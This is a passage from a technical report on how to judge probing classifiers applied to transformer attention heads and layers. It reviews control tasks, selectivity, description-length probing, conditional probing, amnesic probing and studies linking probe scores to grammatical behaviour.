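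The choice of token also changed which attention heads Ma and colleagues found. They tested each choice by suppressing the 30 top-ranked heads for retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B and counting how many retrieval answers stayed much the same. When they ranked heads by the five important tokens, 46.47% of answers stayed much the same. When they used only the first token, 83.53% did, so the first-token ranking had mostly missed the heads that mattered. When they suppressed 50 heads, averaging over the whole answer worked best, with 11.76% of answers staying much the same, compared with 47.76% for the five tokens.

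A researcher who wants to keep the layer average can correct for it by training one more probe per layer, on the average alone, and subtracting its accuracy:

$$\text{gain}_m = \text{acc}\left([\,\bar{x}_l^m \,;\; \bar{x}_l\,]\right) - \text{acc}\left(\bar{x}_l\right)$$

An attention head that scores 0.92 adds a great deal of information if its layer's average scores 0.60, but we learn almost nothing about the head from that score if the average alone scores 0.90.

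## Checking whether a high score comes from the head or from the probe

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from the labels as well as what the attention head's output contains. The easiest thing for a probe to learn is each word's usual tag. If a vector identifies its word, the probe can memorize the tag without any grammatical information from the model. A large probe can also learn part of the grammar itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough examples.

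### A control task for five words

Hewitt and Liang address this by training the same probe on a second task, called a control task, which has no linguistic content and which the probe can solve only by memorising. The control task assigns each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Here is an example for five words, with the random labels drawn from the same three tags as the real ones.

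| Word | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| cat | noun | determiner |
| chased | verb | noun |
| mouse | noun | verb |
| hid | verb | determiner |

"The cat chased the mouse" now has the labels verb, determiner, noun, verb, verb, and "the mouse hid" has verb, verb, determiner. A model's vectors for "cat" and "mouse" probably have something in common because both are nouns. That helps a probe predict the real tags, but not the control labels, which differ for the two words. If "dog" appears only in the test data, the probe may correctly tag it as a noun, but it can only guess the control label. The best possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share guessed correctly among the rest.

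For dependency links, the answer is a position in the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. If "cat" gets the last-word rule, it attaches to "mouse" in our sentence and to "hid" in "the cat hid".

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

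Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using text from the Penn Treebank. These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through one learned matrix, and the neural network probes have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
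|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency links | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, a hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy and 21.6 points of control accuracy. Nearly all the extra capacity goes unused on the real task, and it would have let the probe memorise most of the vocabulary. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy at 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe's input during training and was the usual way of restraining probes, did not help the networks on parts of speech. It did help the bilinear probe on dependency links,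 where selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's running text quotes the 16.7 next to results without dropout, which makes the gap between bilinear probes and networks look larger than it was.)

A probe with low selectivity could have reached a good score by memorising words, but low selectivity does not prove that it did. On dependency links, a probe cannot reach 92.3% this way, however well it does on the control task, because the governor of a word like "mouse" changes from sentence to sentence. There is much more reason to suspect memorisation with parts of speech, because most words nearly always have the same tag.

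Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first contextual layer has higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2 vs. 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). The reversal comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 71.2 in the first layer to 65.2 in the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate only because words are easier to recognise there. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better, a question that later methods answered.

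Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. These tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as those in Jo and Myaeng's maps of attention heads. *Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the method to artificial tasks, such as tracking parity along a sequence, by shuffling entire rows of labels between sequences and retraining the probe ten times. On parity, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, against at least 0.9997 for the real probes. This check is weaker than the original because shuffled labels have no fixed connection to any token, so memorising tokens does not help a probe on new sequences. A control score at chance therefore does not rule out memorising on the real task.

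### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how much effort is needed to reach a probe's accuracy. In its setup, two people both have the model's vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when $p$ is 0.99. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits has to account for the probe too.

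The simpler of their two methods, the online code, covers it indirectly. The sender transmits a tiny first block of labels without any model. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the data runs out:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \;\sum_{t_{s-1} < j \leq t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

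Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_s$ is the number of examples sent by the end of block $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability that the probe trained on those examples gives to a label. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. A probe that does well after a few examples gives a shorter code than one that has to see each word in training before it can label that word, even if both end up equally accurate.

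The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\right]$$

The first term measures how far training moved the distribution over the weights $w$ from its starting point $\alpha$ to its end point $\beta$. The term is small for a simple rule, which needs few precisely set weights.

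Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data and control task, with a probe that had two hidden layers. The code lengths reported here are in kilobits and are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

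Accuracy is most misleading at layer 0. Each word has the same vector there in every context, which is enough to determine its random control label but not the tag of an ambiguous word like "love". The probe therefore scores higher on the random labels than on the real tags, so selectivity is negative. But the random labels take 75% more bits to encode, because the probe has to learn them word by word, while the real tags follow patterns. The variational code leads to the same conclusion, and its training method also prunes the probe. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random labels.

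Description length is also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was always shorter for the real task. Whether the probe was more accurate on layer 1 or layer 2 depended on the random seed, but the code for layer 1 was always clearly shorter. This is evidence against taking the selectivity reversal to mean that layer 2 represents the tags better. The tags are harder to learn from layer 2, and the random labels are harder still.

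A code length grows with the number of examples and labels, so nobody can tell whether 96 kilobits is good without a comparison. It can still rank two attention heads on the same data.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the worry that started all this. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $T$:

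$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

A probe's loss can only overestimate the uncertainty that remains, so a probe with a lower loss always gives a better estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, and a probe that extracts the syntax is no different from one that learns the task.

They then prove something awkward for everyone who probes. Processing data cannot add information about a label, so BERT's vectors cannot contain more about the syntax of a sentence $S$ than $S$ does. Nor can they contain less, if different sentences always give different vectors, because one could then recover the sentence from them:

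$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

All three quantities are therefore equal. A perfect probe would tell us how much a sentence reveals about its syntax, and nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Because each word keeps one label, the control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, and the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. They argue that selecting probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves much memorising. This last objection seems to me the weakest if the aim is to study the model, because the memorising is done by the probe rather than the model.

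Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the limits of the theory. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, on eleven languages. Since BERT's vectors identify the word, BERT should never do worse. On parts of speech it did worse in six of the eleven, even though they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best, so the probes failed to extract information that was there in principle. For dependency labels BERT did better in every language, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the total uncertainty. They conclude that future work should define *ease of extraction* more rigorously, and note that many researchers who prefer simple probes had this in mind all along.

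Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make ease of extraction the goal. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, they point out, but only one of them is any use to a reader without the key. They therefore measure uncertainty relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones:

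$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

Under this definition, computation *can* create usable information by putting it in a form that the permitted probes can read. I think this answers the objection for the study of attention heads. By Pimentel and colleagues' reasoning, almost every head in an encoder would contain everything about the sentence, since two sentences practically never produce the same 64 numbers. Their measure would then be the same for all 144 heads of BERT-base, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

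The drawback is that the result depends on the chosen family of probes. One reason to choose linear probes is that later attention heads also read the residual stream through linear maps. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) extends this idea by giving the probe the form of an attention head, to measure how much syntax an attention head could extract from the vectors it receives.

Conditional probing itself is a small change in procedure. Researchers train one probe on a baseline $B$ joined to the representation, and another on the baseline alone, and subtract:

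$$\text{Perf}([B;R]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The score then measures only what the representation adds to the baseline. (The correction for layer averages in *Cognitive Mirrors* and its companion study has the same form.) With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, the first contextual layer adds 0.22 bits about coarse parts of speech and the second adds 0.20. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gives 0.20 and 0.16 instead. So word identity explains part of the first layer's lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but the first layer still adds more than the second.

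Pimentel and colleagues proposed a related comparison, between a representation and a version of it that keeps only the word's identity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) analysed the errors of this method and of control tasks, and Belinkov reports that the two methods' criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

### What else raises a control score

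Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether that is true in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a short prefix of artificial tokens that gets the frozen GPT-2 to output the label, instead of training a classifier on the model's vectors. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

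| Method | Model | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Network probe | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Network probe | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The two checks give opposite results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, but it does best on the random-model test because it learns almost nothing from a random GPT-2, where always choosing the most common tag would score 12.58.

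The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. Under prompting, it falls from 74.48% for one model to 7.66% for the other. With the network probe, which is a fairer test because it sits outside the model, it still falls from 69.58% to 45.71%. A control score therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recognise words in a particular representation. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared layers, so it restricts the use of selectivity more than it refutes it. Selectivity is a sound way to choose between probes on the same vectors, but a comparison of two attention heads mixes differences in what their outputs contain about grammar with differences in how well those outputs identify words.

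Flaws in the data can also produce a high score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a stretch of text or a pair of stretches from their vectors alone. Many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can label them correctly by memorising them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed those items and repeated the comparison between BERT and a randomly initialised BERT. The table gives the results, in percent, for linear probes on three Penn Treebank tasks. The scores on all items are calculated from the drops reported in the paper.

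| Task | Solvable from memory | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, remaining items | Random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.1 | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Type of dependency | 62.2 | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Whether two words are linked | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

The random model's scores on the first two tasks came largely from repeated items, so removing them greatly widens its gap with BERT. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes on cleaned data may make description length unnecessary, at least for large datasets. The part-of-speech results fit that conclusion, but the last row is harder to reconcile with it, because BERT hardly beats the random model at detecting whether two words are linked, before or after filtering. This may be partly because their probe receives the average of the two words' vectors, which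 is a poor input for a linear classifier. With a hidden layer, the scores on the remaining items are 86.7 for BERT and 80.1 for the random model, which is still a modest gap.

A study of attention heads could easily report accuracy separately for words that never occurred in the probe's training data. But only about 1,600 of the 56,684 part-of-speech test items remain after this filtering, and these are rare words, so the filtered score comes from an unusual sample of the language.

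### What one attention head adds

All these checks concern the relation between a probe and its input. A claim about one attention head needs further evidence, because the head output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of vectors that already contain information from earlier layers.

A probe may find an object label in $o_i$ because the attention head moved information from the correct verb to the object's position. It may also find the label because earlier layers had already encoded that the word was an object, and the head copied this information from the word's own position. Selectivity cannot separate these cases, since the copied information is linguistic and the probe did not memorise it.

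The formula for the head output suggests two comparisons. One is to train the same kind of probe on $x_i$, the layer's input at that position. Suppose a probe for objects scores 90% on the head output and 93% on the layer's input. The label is present in the output, but it was at least as easy to read at that position before the attention head did anything. (The input is also longer, 768 numbers against 64 in BERT-base, so the comparison is fairer if the researcher first reduces it to the same length.)

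The other comparison gives the attention head equal weights, as in the test proposed earlier for minimal pairs, but trains a probe on the result:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j x_j W_V W_O$$

If a probe does as well on $u_i$ as on $o_i$, the attention pattern contributes nothing that the probe can detect. In the invented example at the start of this report, the head's output at "mouse" was (2.19, 0.40), with a strong signal from the verb. Equal weights give (0.6, 0.8) at every word in the sentence.

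That shows a weakness of the comparison. In an encoder, equal weights produce the same vector at every position of a sentence, so a probe on $u_i$ must give all the words the same label. Almost any attention head will beat that on a property of single words, including one that only copies each word's own vector. The test works as it stands for properties of whole sentences. For properties of words, it is better to borrow from conditional probing and give both probes the layer's input as well:

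$$\text{gain} = \text{acc}([x_i\,;\,o_i]) - \text{acc}([x_i\,;\,u_i])$$

An attention head that only copies from its own position now gains almost nothing, because $x_i$ already contains what it copies, while a head that copies from the right verb gains whatever information the verb adds. In a decoder, $u_i$ varies from word to word because each position averages over a different stretch of text, but the same formula applies.

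No published study appears to have run both comparisons on a single attention head with a linguistic probe. Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing only to whole layers. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention patterns of pretrained models with constant ones, but did so to measure how much the models' performance would drop.

In the nearest precedent, *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) made attention uniform in one whole layer of BERT at a time. They tested how well the resulting vectors predicted brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and how well the altered model handled agreement. Uniform attention in layers 1 to 6 improved the brain predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. On eight of 13 agreement and reflexive-pronoun tests,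 at least one altered model also did significantly better than the original. Altering layer 2, for instance, raised accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase from 85% to 93%.

BERT's early attention patterns may still be useful for grammar. The best-scoring layer differs from test to test, and the layer 2 change that helped with prepositional phrases lowered accuracy inside some relative clauses from 79% to 72%. Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the value matrices with the identity matrix, so their results combine the effects of the pattern and the values. A test of one attention head would have to leave its value matrix, $W_V$, unchanged.

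### Two attention heads whose ranking flips

Suppose a researcher trains linear probes on two attention heads in the same layer to predict each word's dependency relation (subject, object, determiner and so on), then tests the probes on 10,000 words. Head A attends mostly from each word to itself, and head B mostly from each word to its governor.

| Attention head | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
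|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 45 | 35 |

A is the better candidate by accuracy, but B is far better by selectivity. With 10,000 words, the standard error of each score is at most half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain either ranking. Smaller samples would be riskier for selectivity than for accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the data requirements of probing* that subtracting a control score doubles the bound on the error. Such bounds shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the doubling takes four times as much data. The researcher should also draw the random labels several times, because one draw may happen to be easy.

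The table does not yet show that B is better. B's output contains little information about the word being labelled, so the control task was bound to be hard. The output does contain information about the governor, so the probe could memorise governors instead, for example by guessing "object" whenever the governor is "chased". The usual control task cannot detect this, but a second one could if its random labels were fixed by the word that receives the most attention. If B scored 78% on that task, its selectivity would drop from 35 to 2.

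Conditional probing gives a more direct comparison. Suppose a probe on the word's embedding alone scores 78%, adding A's output raises the score to 85%, and adding B's output instead raises it to 91%. B then adds 13 points and A adds 7, although A had the higher accuracy when probed alone.

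## Why information a probe finds may not be used by the model

Suppose a linear probe on one attention head's output tells subjects from objects with 90% accuracy on new text. Its selectivity is high, so memorised words don't explain the score. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses this attention head to keep track of subjects, and Belinkov notes that early probing work largely took this step for granted. But the conclusion needs three more premises, and the probe tests none of them:

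1. The head output carries the grammatical property itself, and not something that usually accompanies it.
2. Later parts of the model read the part of the output that carries the property.
3. The model's predictions depend on this copy of the information, and not on a copy elsewhere.

### Where the inference breaks

Most English subjects come before their verb and most objects come after it. A probe could therefore separate subjects from objects quite well using the output of an attention head that signals only whether a verb has already occurred. A control task cannot reveal this, because it detects memorisation and the probe is relying on word order. The problem can show up in sentences where an object comes before its verb, such as "Which mouse did the cat chase?", where a probe that relies on word order would call "mouse" a subject.

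Even if the output does carry the property, later layers may not read it. In the example at the start of this report, a head's output at "mouse" was (2.19, 0.40), with a verb signal in the first coordinate. A probe trained on that coordinate detects the verb, but if every later component reads only the second coordinate, they all receive 0.40 whether the first is 2.19 or 0. Real components read many directions, so they are more likely to read a direction weakly than to ignore it completely. How strongly they read it doesn't affect the probe's accuracy, because training the probe uses nothing computed after the vector it reads.

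The last premise fails when the model represents the same information twice. An earlier layer may already have marked "mouse" as an object, and later layers may rely on that mark instead. Barez and colleagues point out that if removing information leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, this does not prove that the model didn't use it, since another copy or pathway may have taken over.

The philosophy paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition, so it can find information the model doesn't use. Similarly, a map of Toronto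 carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed, but a person navigating with it uses only the information about the streets.

### A failed probe does not show absence

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a property is missing from a representation either, though Belinkov quotes early papers that drew that conclusion. For example, a head output might have two coordinates that share a sign for subjects, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and have opposite signs for objects, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four outputs are equally common, neither coordinate alone predicts the role, and logistic regression does no better than chance. A small neural network can easily learn the rule, and so could the model's next feed-forward block.

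A probe may also fail because it has too few examples or because the researcher gave it the output at the wrong position. Failure is more informative when several kinds of probe fail on plenty of data, including probes at least as powerful as the components that would read the vector.

### Properties that the training task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the MultiNLI dataset they selected 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs, all with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the three answers. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

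They then trained models on each restricted dataset and on ordinary samples of the same size, and probed the resulting sentence vectors. None of the models was a transformer. One added up word vectors, and the others were recurrent networks that combined their states in three different ways. For the network that averaged its states, these were the probe accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

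| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all the models and properties, the advantage from ordinary data was at most 2.7 points. Memorising the target words cannot explain the scores, because no word that determined a label appeared in both the probe's training and test data.

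Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense in the same network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. With random vectors too, accuracy was almost the same whether training had held tense constant (63.1%) or not (63.8%).

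The restricted datasets were not perfectly uniform. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser, and their procedure reproduced the labels of the original probing benchmark only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense data. An artificial task avoids this problem. A model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, while the letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings. Although the *c* was noise, a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less but did the main task equally well.

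These results refute the general rule that models encode only what their task requires. They apply less directly to language models, because tense and number help with predicting words, which is the task those models learn. But a language model may still not use the copy of a property that a researcher finds at one particular place.

### Removing a property from BERT

In the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to remove a property from BERT-base's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. Their tool was iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

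1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Project every vector so that it no longer has any component in the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe scores no more than one point above always choosing the most common label.
5. Give the projected vectors to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

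For a property with two labels and a probe direction $w$, the projection is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The result satisfies $\tilde{h} \cdot w = 0$, so the probe makes the same prediction for every vector. One round is rarely enough because other directions may also predict the property. With 12 coarse parts of speech, each round removed 12 directions, and the procedure took 22 rounds.

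The projection can also damage other information. Suppose a head outputs (2.19, 0.40), where the first number is a verb signal and the second is an animal signal. Suppose also that a probe for verbs has learned the direction (2, 1) because animals happened to occur near verbs in its training data. Projecting out this direction leaves (0.28, −0.56), which removes most of the verb signal and reverses the sign of the animal signal.

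Elazar and colleagues therefore ran two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to test whether the missing property accounted for the damage. This second control restored most of the accuracy for every property except dependency labels, where accuracy reached 73.8%. Retraining might repair some damage by itself, so comparing the result with a model retrained without the labels would make the control more convincing.

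The table shows their results for BERT's final layer, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
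| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with more than 83% accuracy, against a baseline of about 59%, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage from removal (rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.871).

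That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With only six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The procedure also removed between 22 and 738 directions, and Elazar and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the importance of different properties. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one property that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use is enough to show that presence doesn't imply use.

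Even that example depends on the setup. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to repeat the word, which hardly requires phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word masked, as in BERT's training. Removing information about where phrases end lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. This small effect is in the direction one would expect if BERT uses phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer a word from its context.

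The masked test was inconclusive for dependency labels. The procedure removed so much of the vectors that accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as after random removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but their main support is the unmasked test, where accuracy was 7.1% after removing dependency information and 12.3% after random removal. That test also left almost nothing of the vectors.

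The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger, because removing that information makes it predict words of the wrong part of speech. In the masked test, removal lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, in one case "rotate" instead of "and". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before removal and 3,982 after. General damage to the vectors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

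Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run. With unmasked input, probes could decode coarse parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing them hurt word prediction most in layer 11, by 41 points. With masked input, removal hurt prediction most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could decode the property accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to decode can therefore differ from the layer where removing it hurts prediction most. Likewise, ranking BERT's 144 attention heads by probe accuracy may not show which heads matter most for its predictions.

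The experiment also provides evidence that a model can still have access to information that a linear probe fails to find. After Elazar and colleagues had reduced linear probes to chance on one of the first seven layers, with unmasked input, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of the property, perhaps from the identity of the words or from traces that a linear probe cannot detect. This result counts against the paper's statement that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

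In other experiments, models did use what a probe detected. Belinkov describes one from 2018 in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number on the internal states of a recurrent language model. When they adjusted those states along the probe's gradients, the model got subject-verb agreement right more often, and its predictions in general changed little. Because models use what a probe detects in some cases but not others, researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it does.

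### Syntax probes and grammar in 32 models

If syntax probes measured something models rely on, models with better probe scores might also be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight transformers with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts distances in the dependency tree. The second was a variant that rotates the vectors and then rescales each coordinate. The third predicted each word's governor. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its vector in later layers. For each model, they chose the layer with the best treebank score, but they trained the rotating probe only on the structural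 probe's best layer.

They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and tested whether the attachment scores predicted the models' accuracy on its minimal pairs. In the table, the slope is the change in BLiMP accuracy, in points, associated with a one-point increase in the probe's score. The adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the probe explains, and it can be slightly negative when the probe explains nothing.

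| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Governor | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |

None of the three was a significant predictor. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance on such tests at all, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no relation, but also with a gain of three points on BLiMP for every ten on the probe. The 32 models also include close relatives, such as four sizes of GPT-2, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent cases.

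Looking at each grammatical phenomenon separately changed little. For subject-verb agreement, which should depend on syntax more than most, the structural probe's slope was −0.108 and far from significant. After correction for testing 13 phenomena, the only significant results were for anaphor agreement, in which a word like "herself" has to match its antecedent. The adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the rotating variant.

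Agarwal and colleagues advise caution about this exception because of results from a control probe. A generally better model may have better vectors and better grammar without one causing the other, so they trained a probe on a task without syntax, predicting the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This probe's performance significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.299. They call that surprising, but irregular forms depend largely on knowledge of individual words, which GloVe might well reflect. The control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement, and the structural probe remained a significant predictor of it in a regression that included both probes. The exception may be real, but it covers only one of 13 phenomena.

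Agarwal and colleagues also compared the structural probe's results with the model's on individual sentences. They used four difficult sets of minimal pairs, two about agreement and two about question words and the gaps they leave. For each pair, they checked whether the probe found the critical link between words and whether the model got the pair right. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", which a model needs to choose the plural verb. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

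How low that is depends on how often each outcome is correct. If the probe is right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, and the two are unrelated, they match with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the probe is right 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, and their outcomes are unrelated, they should match 54% of the time. A match of 40% to 60% is therefore about what unrelated outcomes would produce on hard sentences like these. A third comparison, of whole trees, also found little sign of a link. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right.

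The study included no interventions, so it cannot show that a model ignores its syntactic information. All 32 models might have enough of that information and use it, in which case differences in probe scores would predict nothing. This objection applies less to the comparison of single sentences, but the probe may also miss links that the model represents in some other form.

Agarwal et al. and Elazar et al. both probed whole layers. An attention head's output is only one contribution to a layer's vector, so a probe score for a single head is even weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. The sentence-by-sentence check can still be applied to a head. For each sentence, a researcher can record whether a probe on the head's output, or the head's attention pattern, links the verb to the right subject, and whether the model chooses the right verb. If the two results are unrelated, the head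 is a poor candidate for explaining agreement. If they match, the reason may only be that long or unusual sentences make errors more likely in both.

### Decoding and steering in 2026

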